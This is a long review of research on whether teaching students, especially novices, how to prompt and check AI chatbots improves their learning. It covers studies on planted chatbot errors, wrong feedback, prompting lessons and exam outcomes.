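# Does guidance from instructors help students with little prior knowledge use AI chatbots well?

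## The question and the ideas behind it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any school or university subject, and many students study with them. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a College Board survey in which 84% of American high school students had used generative AI for schoolwork. Novices, meaning students who know little about the subject, are badly placed to ask a chatbot good questions or notice its mistakes, though they might seem to have the most to gain from a tool that explains things on request. Long experience with chatbots does not give them the subject knowledge they lack.

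Teachers and researchers have tried to help students by guiding their chatbot use. Guidance here means temporary support from a teacher, a lesson or the software itself. The alternative is unguided access, where students have a chatbot but no teaching or built-in limits on how to use it. Guidance could change what students type without teaching them more about the subject. It could also teach everyone more but widen the gap between novices and other students. Effects on chatbot use, on learning and on that gap therefore each need separate evidence.

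### Four steps in using a chatbot

Suppose two students in an introductory physics course, Mara and Tom, have the same homework problem. Someone on a roof 25 metres above the ground throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, how long does the ball take to reach the ground? (The answer is 5 seconds.) Mara understood the earlier chapters, but Tom did not. Both give the problem to the same chatbot. To learn from it, each student has to work out what they don't know, ask about it, judge the reply and decide whether to continue.

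Mara has written down the equation for the ball's height and knows she is unsure whether the 25 metres takes a plus or a minus sign. Tom knows only that he cannot start, and he may not know that sign conventions exist. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat a subject as a set of knowledge components, reusable units such as the formula for the area of a circle. They argue that students in an unfamiliar subject struggle to say which component they need because they cannot yet connect a concrete problem to these units.

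A student's diagnosis of the problem shapes the question they ask. Mara asks for a hint about the sign and tells the chatbot not to solve the problem, while Tom pastes in the whole text. Mara's request is instrumental help-seeking, which means asking for just enough help to stay in control of the task. Tom's is executive help-seeking, which means asking for the answer outright. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) takes both terms from work of the early 1980s. Requests as targeted as Mara's seem to be uncommon. When Jin and colleagues collected the chats of 44 undergraduates in a web-programming course, fewer than a quarter of the questions specified both the knowledge and the kind of help the student wanted, and a fifth specified neither. These figures cover the whole class, so they show that asking is hard but not how much harder it is for novices.

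Students must then judge the chatbot's reply. Suppose it answered 4 seconds. Mara could catch the error, because the ball takes 2 seconds to rise and 2 to fall back to roof level, and it still has 25 metres to fall. Tom couldn't, because he has nothing to check the number against. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner must supply to tell usable output from unusable output before learning from it. They argue that the burden falls hardest on weaker students because checking requires the knowledge those students lack. Chatbots now make few outright errors on problems this simple. In the Python course that Yi and colleagues ran, GPT-4o answered the assignment problems so reliably that students had hardly any mistakes to correct. But Dang and Nguyen also include in the burden the work of checking whether an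 explanation matches the course, and a correct solution can still use a method that Tom has never seen.

Last, each student decides whether to go on. Mara takes her hint back to the equation and might then try a taller roof. Tom has his answer of 5 seconds and sees no sign that he has more to ask. Yi and colleagues looked for such habits in the chat logs of students who had GPT for an assignment. All of them were new to the course topic, so prior knowledge here meant prerequisites, such as the mathematics behind game theory. Students who knew more were more likely to try a problem first, to question the reply or to correct it. In the game theory course, the chance of working this way was 16 percentage points higher with each step up from low to middle to high prior knowledge. The researchers did not assign anyone a habit, so the link could partly reflect motivation or general study skill.

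### Scaffolding and the expertise reversal effect

Educational psychologists call the kind of help Tom needs scaffolding. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the term in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how a tutor helps small children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The children do most of the building, and the tutor does what they cannot yet do. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six parts of the tutor's job, including reducing the number of steps, pointing out where the child's work differs from the ideal solution, and controlling frustration. A tutor might draw the ball's path for Tom and ask him only where the ball is after 4 seconds.

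Scaffolding is support that is meant to be temporary. A review of ten years of research, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), identifies three features: contingency (the help fits what the learner currently understands), fading (the help shrinks over time) and the transfer of responsibility to the learner. Jin and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in their software, HelpCoach, which asks a student to revise a vague question before sending it and stops interrupting once the student's first drafts are specific enough. If support never fades, a teacher can't tell whether the student could manage alone. Students can also refuse the help. Neagu and colleagues found that students on real learning platforms often ignored a chatbot's hints and pressed for what they wanted, which is less embarrassing than doing so with a human tutor.

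The case for giving novices more support than other students rests on the expertise reversal effect, the finding that detailed guidance that helps novices can hinder students who already know the material. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect through the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. People who know a subject have organised knowledge in long-term memory that packs many details into one unit and directs their attention to what matters. Novices lack that knowledge and have to search by trial and error, which can use up the working memory they need for learning. Step-by-step guidance substitutes for the missing knowledge. Students who already have the knowledge must still read the guidance and reconcile it with what they know, which takes up working memory for no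 gain.

Worked examples, problems with every step of the solution written out, are a standard case. They spare novices from searching for a solution, but *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) explains that students with more expertise waste effort processing steps they already know. If Mara had to read a full solution that measured height downwards, she would need to translate it into her own version before using it.

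Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With high rather than low support, students with little prior knowledge did about 0.5 standard deviations better, while students with a lot of prior knowledge did about 0.4 standard deviations worse. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and it lets researchers compare results from different tests. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

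### Two rival predictions

If this reasoning carries over to chatbots, guidance on how to use them should help novices most. Mara already diagnoses, asks and checks, so instructions to do so would add little and might slow her down. Tom does none of this, so he has more to gain.

Whether this carries over to chatbots depends on what the guidance contains. A worked solution to a mechanics problem teaches some mechanics, but a lesson that tells Tom to ask specific questions and verify the replies does not, and he needs some mechanics to do either. According to Kalyuga, guidance works by replacing missing knowledge, which suggests that general advice about chatbots may help novices less than guidance that also gives an overview of the subject.

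Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested a map of this kind. Their participants, mostly engineering undergraduates at Texas A&M University, spent three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some of the novices who studied with ChatGPT also received a roadmap of the essential topics and an order in which to study them. Those given the roadmap averaged 45% on the final exam, against 38% for novices with ChatGPT alone, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Requiring an extra hour of study each day made no difference. Only novices received the roadmap, so the trial cannot show whether stronger students would have gained as much from it.

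The rival prediction is that students who already know more benefit more from any new tool, including guidance. Researchers call this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that whoever has will be given more. The opposite pattern, in which weaker students catch up, is the compensation effect. Outside AI, neither holds as a general rule. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) gathered 493 studies, 69 of which could be used to compare what students knew beforehand with how much of the possible improvement they then made. The average correlation was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero, where 1 would mean that students who knew more always gained more and −1 that they always gained less. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. Lessons that included written instruction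 tended to favour students who knew more. Chatbots teach largely in writing, which gives the rival prediction some support, though the meta-analysis was not about chatbots.

Studies of AI access have not settled the question either. Yi and colleagues gave GPT to only some of their 318 students, chosen at random. In both courses, students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge appeared to gain more from it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Anand and Idan found that prior knowledge did not significantly change how much participants gained from ChatGPT, although those who knew very little seemed to get no clear advantage from it over ordinary resources. The result may also depend on when students are tested. On the AI learning platform in *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), higher-achieving students improved early and lower-achieving students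 later, so a test in the first weeks would have supported the Matthew effect more than a test at the end.

Dang and Nguyen reconcile the two predictions by arguing that stronger students should gain most when each student has to judge the chatbot's output, and weaker students when someone else has already judged it. They studied a first-year economics course at a British university in which a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides before students saw them. Only one half of the course had these materials. Compared with the other half and with the previous year, the share of marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. This result fits their argument but does not prove it. The average mark in the half with the materials barely rose, and most of the measured advantage came from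 a fall in the other half. The weaker students may also have benefited from having more to study, whether or not a tutor had checked it.

### Performance with and without the chatbot

Suppose Tom copies the chatbot's answer of 5 seconds into his homework. He gets the same mark as Mara, but in an exam without the chatbot he would do no better than before. Assisted performance is how well a student does while the chatbot is available. Unaided performance is how well the student does later without it, and it is the better measure of learning.

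Students can score higher on work done with AI without scoring higher on their own. In a course on mathematical proof, students with earlier access to two AI tools earned higher homework scores, but *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found no significant difference on the next exam, which they took without AI. Access to AI can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI scored higher on a test that forbade it, and the advantage remained a week later. A single study session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter.

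Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found the same split across the research on schools. Students do better on practice problems and writing tasks while they have AI, but results are mixed once they no longer have it. Of the more than 800 papers they collected, only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and those 20 largely did not examine the effect on inequality.

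Novices may fall further behind other students even when everyone's test scores rise. For example, a class might take the same kind of test before and after a term of guided chatbot use, scored out of 100 and taken without a chatbot each time.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Stronger students | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Gap between them | 20 | 25 | |

Both groups have learned, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 25. It would have narrowed only if the novices had gained more than the stronger students' 15 points. If they had reached 60, for instance, the gap would have shrunk to 15. Percentage gains can hide the change, since each group here improved by a quarter of its starting score. In a real class, chance also affects the averages, so researchers need a statistical test of whether the gap itself has changed. A study of only the novices would have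 shown their 10-point gain but not the wider gap.

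## What goes wrong when novices use a chatbot without guidance

Tom could go wrong at any of the four steps, but the third, judging the reply, is the easiest to test. Researchers can plant mistakes in a chatbot's answers and count how many students find them. Students whose chatbot makes mistakes do much worse than students whose chatbot makes none, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would have learned more with no help at all.

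### Planted errors in introductory statistics

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. Their 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. They could check anything they doubted in an online textbook or with search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

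Few participants caught the errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the university where Li works, reports that the average chance of successfully reporting an error was about 15%. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error but not reported it, though the bonus gave them a reason to. Otherwise, the set-up made checking easier than it is at home, because a button reminded participants that the chatbot might be wrong.

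The gap of roughly 35 percentage points comes from a quasi-experimental study. Without full random assignment, the researchers relied on statistical modelling to separate the effect of the errors from other differences between participants. The gap also measures assisted performance rather than lost learning, so a low score may partly reflect wrong information passed straight into an answer. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can succeed at a task).

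The experiment also doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors, but in 2023 they made them often enough to affect marks. In *Can Students without Prior Knowledge Use ChatGPT to Answer Test Questions?* (2023), groups of 41 to 56 computer engineering students used ChatGPT to answer old test questions on topics they had not yet studied. Overall, they scored 0.16 standard deviations below earlier students who had taken the same questions as a quiz or exam. Depending on the question, their scores ranged from 2.55 standard deviations below to 1.23 above. ChatGPT helped most with conceptual questions and with analysing code, and least with completing code and with questions that contained images. Chatbots have improved so much since then that novices repeating the exercise would probably score far better, but their marks would still be poor evidence of what they had learned.

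Rarer errors matter less to a class as a whole. If an error lowers scores by 35 points on each problem it affects, the class average falls by 17.5 points when errors affect half the problems, and by 0.7 points when they affect one in 50. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a student who has had 49 good answers has little reason to check the fiftieth. In Li's study, participants who trusted the chatbot less more often reported its errors correctly.

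### Checking an answer against one's own knowledge

Many of Li's participants saw no need to check a reply unless it conflicted with something they knew. This takes little effort and works well for someone like Mara, who knows the subject, but Tom knows too little to notice a conflict when an answer is wrong.

Half-remembering a rule could leave him even worse off. Suppose he recalls that a ball takes as long to come down as to go up, but forgets about the roof. He would then accept a wrong answer of 4 seconds from the chatbot because it matches his own mistake (over-reliance) and reject the right answer of 5 seconds because it doesn't (under-reliance).

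Other participants did not check the chatbot's answers because they assumed it knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Its fluent, confident replies encouraged this assumption. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive overload as another cause. A novice who is struggling to follow the statistics has little working memory left to doubt what the chatbot says.

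Even a careful fact-check would miss some flaws in a chatbot's answer. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) asked students to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside sample solutions. They did this adequately within the limits of their own knowledge. Beyond those limits, they found it much harder to tell a complete solution from a ChatGPT answer that contained nothing incorrect but missed the main point of the problem. To notice the omission, a student has to know what should have been there. This problem could outlast the factual errors of early chatbots, because an answer can be accurate and still leave out what a particular student needed.

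In Li's study, people with less chatbot experience and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics suffered larger drops in practice accuracy when they encountered errors. Stevens News does not list novices among those who reported fewer errors, which suggests that prior knowledge may have affected how much a missed error hurt participants more than how likely they were to miss it. A participant who already knew some statistics could miss a false statement and still solve the problem from memory, while a novice had little to rely on besides the chatbot. Li suggests waiting to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics.

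### Learning from wrong feedback

If errors mislead novices and novices cannot spot them, wrong feedback should be worse than none. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues tested this in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) with 252 learners, who worked on twelve mathematics problems on an online learning platform. They randomly assigned the learners to four groups. Three groups received feedback from a language model, which was accurate for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson. The researchers used the first scores to measure prior knowledge and the change in scores to measure learning.

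Learners whose feedback was accurate and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved more than those with no feedback, though the always-wrong group also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant advantage over those with none. The more errors learners received, the less accurate they rated the feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group detected the errors, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics.

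That explanation fits the longer working times, but the trial did not test it separately. It might also account for the odd result in the half-wrong group, since a student who finds half the feedback correct may trust the rest, while one who finds it all wrong soon learns to work without it. Repeating the same test questions probably raised everyone's scores a little, but the group without feedback repeated them too, so this cannot explain the difference between groups.

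Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, which supports the view that judging a reply takes subject knowledge. The effect of feedback on learning did not differ significantly between them and novices, but the trial could easily have missed a real difference. If its four groups were equal in size, each had 63 learners, and dividing each group into weaker and stronger halves leaves about 31 in each half.

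Steinbach and colleagues also asked learners how useful they found the feedback, but the published abstract gives two incompatible results, so neither can be relied on. According to one sentence, learners in the always-wrong group rated the feedback as more useful than the other two feedback groups did. According to a later sentence, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that made none, and looked mainly at practice problems. Steinbach and colleagues compared wrong feedback with no feedback, and tested learning afterwards. Steinbach and colleagues' learners could also detect errors more easily. A learner can check a step in a calculation by redoing it, but can't check a statement about what a statistical term means that way. It is also easier to notice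 that a long run of feedback is unreliable than to find the one false statement in an otherwise accurate conversation. Tom's chatbot is usually right, so his situation is closer to having to find that one false statement.

### Weak questions and heavy use

Students can also go wrong when choosing a prompt, before they have a reply to judge. In *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) asked middle-school students to carry out science investigations with ChatGPT. The students often chose weak prompts and seldom challenged the answers, according to the summary in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), by Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues. Those who rated their AI expertise higher tended to do worse.

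This seems at odds with Li's finding that people with more experience of chatbots reported more errors. But experience is not the same as self-rated expertise, and students who feel expert may see less reason to question a reply. Weak prompts from middle school students may reflect their age as much as a lack of scientific knowledge. Clerc and colleagues point out that using a chatbot well requires students to monitor and regulate their own thinking, and those skills are still developing in middle school.

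Students who are already struggling may turn to chat more often than their classmates. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, offered two tools to students learning to write proofs in a university discrete mathematics course. One tool commented on a proof the student had already attempted and highlighted its weak passages, but did not allow open conversation. The other was a chatbot instructed to reply with questions and partial hints, so access to it was not fully unguided. Of the 155 students who joined, a randomly chosen half got both tools after the first midterm exam, and the other half got them after the second.

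Earlier access temporarily raised homework scores by 2.7 points but made no significant difference on either of the next two midterms. Between the second and third midterms, when everyone had access, Chen and colleagues found that students with lower marks on the second midterm used both tools more. A student who had scored 10 points lower than another with the same self-efficacy sent about 18 more messages to the chatbot. Every 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a mark about 3 points lower on the third midterm, even after the researchers controlled for self-efficacy and the previous mark. They found no such link for the tool that reviewed proofs.

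Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the chatbot lowered anyone's marks, because struggling students are more likely both to ask for help and to do badly in the next exam. In the first version of their study, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), the link between chatbot use and marks on the third midterm shrank by about a third once they took account of self-efficacy and homework marks. Differences in study time, which they did not measure, might explain more of the link. If the chatbot did serious harm, the students who got it first should also have fallen behind on the second midterm. They scored 2.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proof-review tool may have made up for some harm from the chatbot, but they could not check this because every student had both tools.

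The safest way to use these results is to treat a high message count as a warning sign. When a student sends hundreds of messages, a teacher has some reason to ask whether that student is struggling, whatever effect the messages have on their learning.

### Unguided access that raised test scores

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gives the best reason to doubt that unguided access is generally bad for novices. In this trial, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on the topic. All had a short introductory text and could search the web. Randomly selected students could also use ChatGPT or any other AI tool however they liked. Both groups then took a test without AI, notes or the internet.

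Nearly all of these students were novices in their assigned topic. They answered only 30% of the questions correctly on an initial quiz and rated their own knowledge at 1.5 out of 10. On a test after the study period, students without AI averaged 56%, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. On a surprise test a week later, the advantage was 5.1 points, also 0.27 standard deviations. Only about two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI used it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

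Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the test rules, according to their own reports or a supervisor's. The researchers estimate cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on the first test.

The trial does not show whether novices gained as much as students who knew more, because the researchers did not compare the gains of students with low and high scores on the opening quiz. They used the quiz to make their estimates more precise. Few students knew much about the topics. The researchers did compare students by college grades and by scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. On the first test, access to AI raised the scores of the bottom quarter by only about 0.05 standard deviations on either measure. By grades, the other three quarters gained 0.19 to 0.29. The researchers say that AI may therefore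 widen gaps, but each quarter held only about 50 students, so the estimates are rough. The college is also selective, and even the bottom quarter by SAT averaged 1185, which is better than about three-quarters of everyone who takes the test.

How students used ChatGPT may explain why some of them learned more. The researchers used conversation logs to separate students who had it explain ideas or comment on their writing from students who had it write for them. The second group handed in better first essays than students without AI, by about 0.5 standard deviations, but this advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote unaided. Their test scores were then slightly higher than those of students without AI, but not significantly so. Students who had asked for explanations or comments were 0.29 standard deviations ahead on the second test, a difference just short of the usual threshold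 for significance. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the mathematics course. Those who asked for explanations or comments may have been keener to learn from the start.

The conditions of the experiment also favoured learning. Students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, supervisors watched the room, and anyone who finished early had to wait until 50 minutes into the hour-long session. Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, and spent more of that time reading and searching. At home, they might use a chatbot to finish sooner. The Middlebury researchers cite work by Strömberg, Lei and Wu in Chinese secondary schools, where AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The drop in exam results was mainly among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got unusually high marks for it.

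Other trials have also found both gains and losses. The researchers pooled randomised experiments that tested students without AI afterwards and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. These experiments included both ordinary chatbots and specially designed tutors, and their results varied widely. In one of them, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with a standard version of GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in an exam without it.

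### Conclusions that fit both sets of results

The physics study and Steinbach's trial both found that students who know less about a subject are worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The Middlebury experiment did not test whether students noticed mistakes, so it gives no reason to doubt this finding. Li's study shows that this weakness can do harm when a chatbot gives false information, even with a textbook within reach.

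Novices can still learn more with an unguided chatbot than without one. The Middlebury students did, even though they knew almost nothing about their topics. But they were strong students, working from a reliable text on well-documented topics. A chatbot that is nearly always right on such topics can teach a lot even to someone who couldn't catch its mistakes. Students who lack both knowledge of the subject and good study habits are probably the most at risk. The small gains in Middlebury's bottom quarter are only weak evidence of how those students would do.

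Habits may matter too, though the evidence is thinner. A week later, the Middlebury students who had asked for explanations were doing somewhat better than those who had asked for finished work, but the estimates were imprecise and the students had chosen for themselves what to ask for. If asking for explanations causes the learning, teaching Tom to do it should help him. But if it is mainly a habit of able and motivated students, he could learn to type the same requests as Mara and gain very little. Only an experiment that teaches some students to ask for explanations and leaves others to their own habits can show which is true.

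## Teaching students how to ask

Several research groups have run experiments, mostly at universities, in which students were taught how to write prompts for chatbots. Short lessons clearly change the prompts students write when tested on prompt writing. It is less certain that students then learn more of the subject they are studying. Few of the experiments measured what students knew beforehand, so how much novices benefit is mostly unknown.

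### The six parts of a pedagogical prompt

In a pedagogical prompt, a student asks a chatbot to act as a tutor and give hints, explanations or examples instead of a finished solution. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed the term in *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* and divided such a prompt into six parts. Five describe the student's situation, and the sixth specifies how the chatbot should teach.

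Suppose Tom is also taking a first programming course. His program should add the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and print 15, but it prints 10. He used `range(1, 5)`, which in Python starts at 1 and stops before 5, so the program never adds the last number. His first impulse is to paste in the code and type "fix my code". The chatbot would change the 5 to a 6, and Tom would hand in a working program without knowing what had been wrong. A prompt with all six parts might read as follows.

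| Part | What Tom writes |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's role | Act as my tutor for a first programming course. |
| The student's level | I'm a beginner, so keep the code and the explanations simple. |
| The problem | I have to add the whole numbers from 1 to 5. Here is my code. It prints 10 and should print 15. |
| The difficulty | I need help finding out why the output is wrong. |
| Guardrails (limits on the reply) | Don't show me the corrected code. |
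| The teaching method | Ask me one guiding question at a time and wait for my answer. |

The chatbot might then ask Tom which numbers his program adds. He would list them, see that 5 is missing, and have a reason to look up how `range` works.

Tom could reuse the lines about role, level and guardrails for every assignment in the course, and copy the problem from the assignment sheet. Choosing a teaching method is harder. Xiao and colleagues recommend worked examples when students are learning to write a type of code, and questions that make them explain their reasoning when they are finding and fixing errors. Few students know the research behind this advice, and the researchers suggest software could offer ready-made methods to pick from.

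Naming the difficulty depends most on knowing the subject. Mara would write that her program seems to leave out the last number and ask whether `range` is supposed to do that, while Tom can only say that the output is wrong.

### Four lessons in one programming course

In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of teaching these six parts at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They randomly assigned each of the 1,024 students in an introductory programming course to one of four lessons, given in the eighth week.

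The first group read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, with a warning that asking it for answers had lowered other students' exam scores. The second group read three comic strips about a student stuck on a programming problem, each with a good prompt for that problem. The third group saw the same comic strips and built the prompts themselves, choosing one of three options for each part. The fourth group made the same choices and also wrote each part in their own words, while GPT-4o pointed out anything missing.

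Students wrote prompts in the first week of the course, right after the lesson, and again about six weeks later. Graders awarded up to one point for each of the six parts. The average score in the first week was about 24% of the maximum, even though most students use chatbots regularly. The table shows each group's gain from the first week, in percentage points, and its average final exam mark.

| Lesson | Typical time | Gain right after | Gain six weeks later | Final exam |
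|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a reminder | 1 minute | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Reading examples | 3 minutes | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts | 11 minutes | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 37 minutes | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

Students made most of the immediate gain in about three minutes, when reading three examples raised their scores by 39 points. The writing exercise added 12 more points but took another 34 minutes. Before designing the lesson, Xiao and colleagues surveyed 36 programming instructors, and most wanted to give it one to two hours. The argument for a longer lesson is that students may remember more of it. All three groups that saw full prompts lost more than half their gain within six weeks, but the writing group kept the most.

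The differences between groups are good evidence that the lessons worked, because students were randomly assigned to them. It is less certain that the reminder caused its group's 8-point gain. No group went without a lesson, and seven weeks of the course separated the first test from the second, so these students might have improved a little anyway. The reminder probably did have some effect, since nearly all the immediate gain came from guardrails and teaching methods, which it had hinted at.

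A higher score also does not necessarily mean a more useful prompt. The graders looked for the same six parts that three of the groups had just studied, so part of the gain shows only that students had learned the list. A sixth of the score came from giving the chatbot a tutor's role. The reading group's gain on that part fell from 48 points right after the lesson to 5 points six weeks later. If a chatbot teaches just as well without being told it is a tutor, this drop matters little. One of the 22 students who tried an early version of the writing exercise called the line assigning that role redundant. The trial did not compare the chatbot's replies to better and worse prompts.

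### Copying an instructor's example

Reading examples worked almost as well as longer exercises at first, which raises the question of what students take from an example. Sun and Deng (2025), in *Using Generative AI to Enhance Experiential Learning*, studied this in six courses at a business college in California. Each instructor gave the class one prompt to try in ChatGPT and asked students to write their own. The researchers sorted the instructors' and students' prompts by the kind of knowledge and thinking they called for, such as explaining a concept or criticising a piece of writing.

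Among 46 students who had never used ChatGPT, the kind of prompt they wrote was related to the kind their instructor had given them. Among 17 students who had used it before, the relationship was not statistically significant, probably because the group was too small. The data do not show that instructors influence beginners with ChatGPT more than experienced users, since the measured relationship was no weaker in the experienced group. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), it was 0.38 among first-time users and 0.41 among experienced ones for kinds of knowledge, and 0.42 and 0.72 for kinds of thinking.

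The relationship may not come from copying, because students in each course shared a subject as well as an instructor's prompt. Students in a database course will ask about databases whatever prompt the instructor shows them. Students also often wrote easier prompts than the ones they had practised with. Just over half practised with a prompt that involved reflecting on their own skills or judging their own work, but only nine wrote one like it. About three-fifths wrote prompts that asked for basic understanding. Sun and Deng had no comparison group and did not test learning. They recorded students' experience with ChatGPT but not their knowledge of the subject.

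### From better prompts to better marks

Students in the Toronto trial took the final exam in person without AI, and the four groups' average marks did not differ significantly. The estimates are consistent with a true difference of up to 7.6 percentage points between any two groups, so the longer lessons could have raised marks by a few points or not at all. The exam results also cannot show whether a lesson is better than no lesson, because even the lowest-scoring group had read the reminder.

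Marks may have been similar because students who had learned more about prompting did not use it more. When Xiao and colleagues asked students how often they had prompted AI for help with learning since the lesson, every group averaged more than once a week, and the reminder group reported the highest figure. The researchers also point out that a good first prompt only starts a conversation. Students still have to answer the chatbot's questions and think about its replies, and the trial did not record whether they did. Timing may also have mattered, because the lesson came in week 8 of a 13-week course, when students had probably already covered much of the exam material.

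Students who write better prompts may well get higher marks, but that would not show that the prompts helped. A student who understands loops can both ask precise questions about them and answer exam questions about them. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes* (2025) reports that in a graduate robotics course, clear prompts aimed at understanding were associated with more learning, but students whose software guided them towards structured prompts learned no more than the others. The Toronto trial avoided the problem of differences in prior understanding by choosing at random which students learned to write better prompts, and those students' exam marks were not measurably higher.

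*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did find better test results. All participants first studied the same slides about construction. The researchers then randomly assigned them to review the slides, question a chatbot freely, or make five kinds of request to the same chatbot in a fixed order. Students given the fixed order began by asking for a short explanation of a concept, its most important points and a real-world example. Later steps had them distinguish the concept from others and correct their understanding.

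Students who followed the sequence scored about 2 to 3 points higher, out of 18, on questions that asked for explanation and reasoning, but did no better on multiple-choice questions. Students who questioned the chatbot freely did about as well as those who reviewed the slides. This is some evidence that asking for explanations causes learning, rather than just being something able students do. However, the students had the wording in front of them and only needed to fill in the concept, so the experiment shows that good questions can help, but not that students can learn to come up with them. The Toronto exam may have shown so little because students there rarely asked such questions once nobody was telling them to.

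### Confidence and skill

Students often come out of these lessons more confident, whether or not they have become more skilled. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, gave first-year engineering students a 45-minute lesson in getting a chatbot to write correct code. Most were not taking a programming course. The lesson included a template for describing a program's input, its output and how to get from one to the other. A comparison group spent the same time learning to read code. On a test of prompting a chatbot for working programs, scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the other. With only 55 students, that difference could be due to chance. Confidence rose by 35.4 points after the prompting lesson and by 21.9 after the other, a statistically significant difference.

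The comparison group's confidence rose by more than 20 points without any lesson in prompting. Taking a prompting test twice may be enough to make students feel more confident. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) describes a similar result from a school module. Students' confidence rose by about 10% on average, but their scores on a test of recognising good prompts stayed at 4.4 out of 6. Many had scored well before the module, so scores had little room to rise. Students who used AI more often also tended to write better first prompts, so prompt scores partly reflect practice with chatbots.

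Unlike the Toronto lesson, Tran's aimed to improve assisted performance, but a gap between confidence and skill could matter for both. In the study by Abdelghani and colleagues, students who felt more expert with AI tended to do worse. The Toronto results are more reassuring, because students whose confidence rose more also tended to improve more at writing prompts, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

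### Whether novices gained as much

Xiao and colleagues checked whether some students gained more from their lessons than others. They found no reliable difference by programming ability, and they tell instructors that they do not need to tailor the lesson to it. They also warn that their results do not establish that the lessons worked equally well for everyone, and this warning deserves more weight than the advice.

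In the first week, the researchers asked students how well they understood basic concepts and how confident they were at programming tasks, but did not test their programming ability. Novices can misjudge both, partly because they do not know what they are missing. The students in the analysis also did not rate themselves as novices. Their average rating was above the level described as able to read and trace code that uses a concept, so a comparison between less and more confident students in this class may have included few people in Tom's position.

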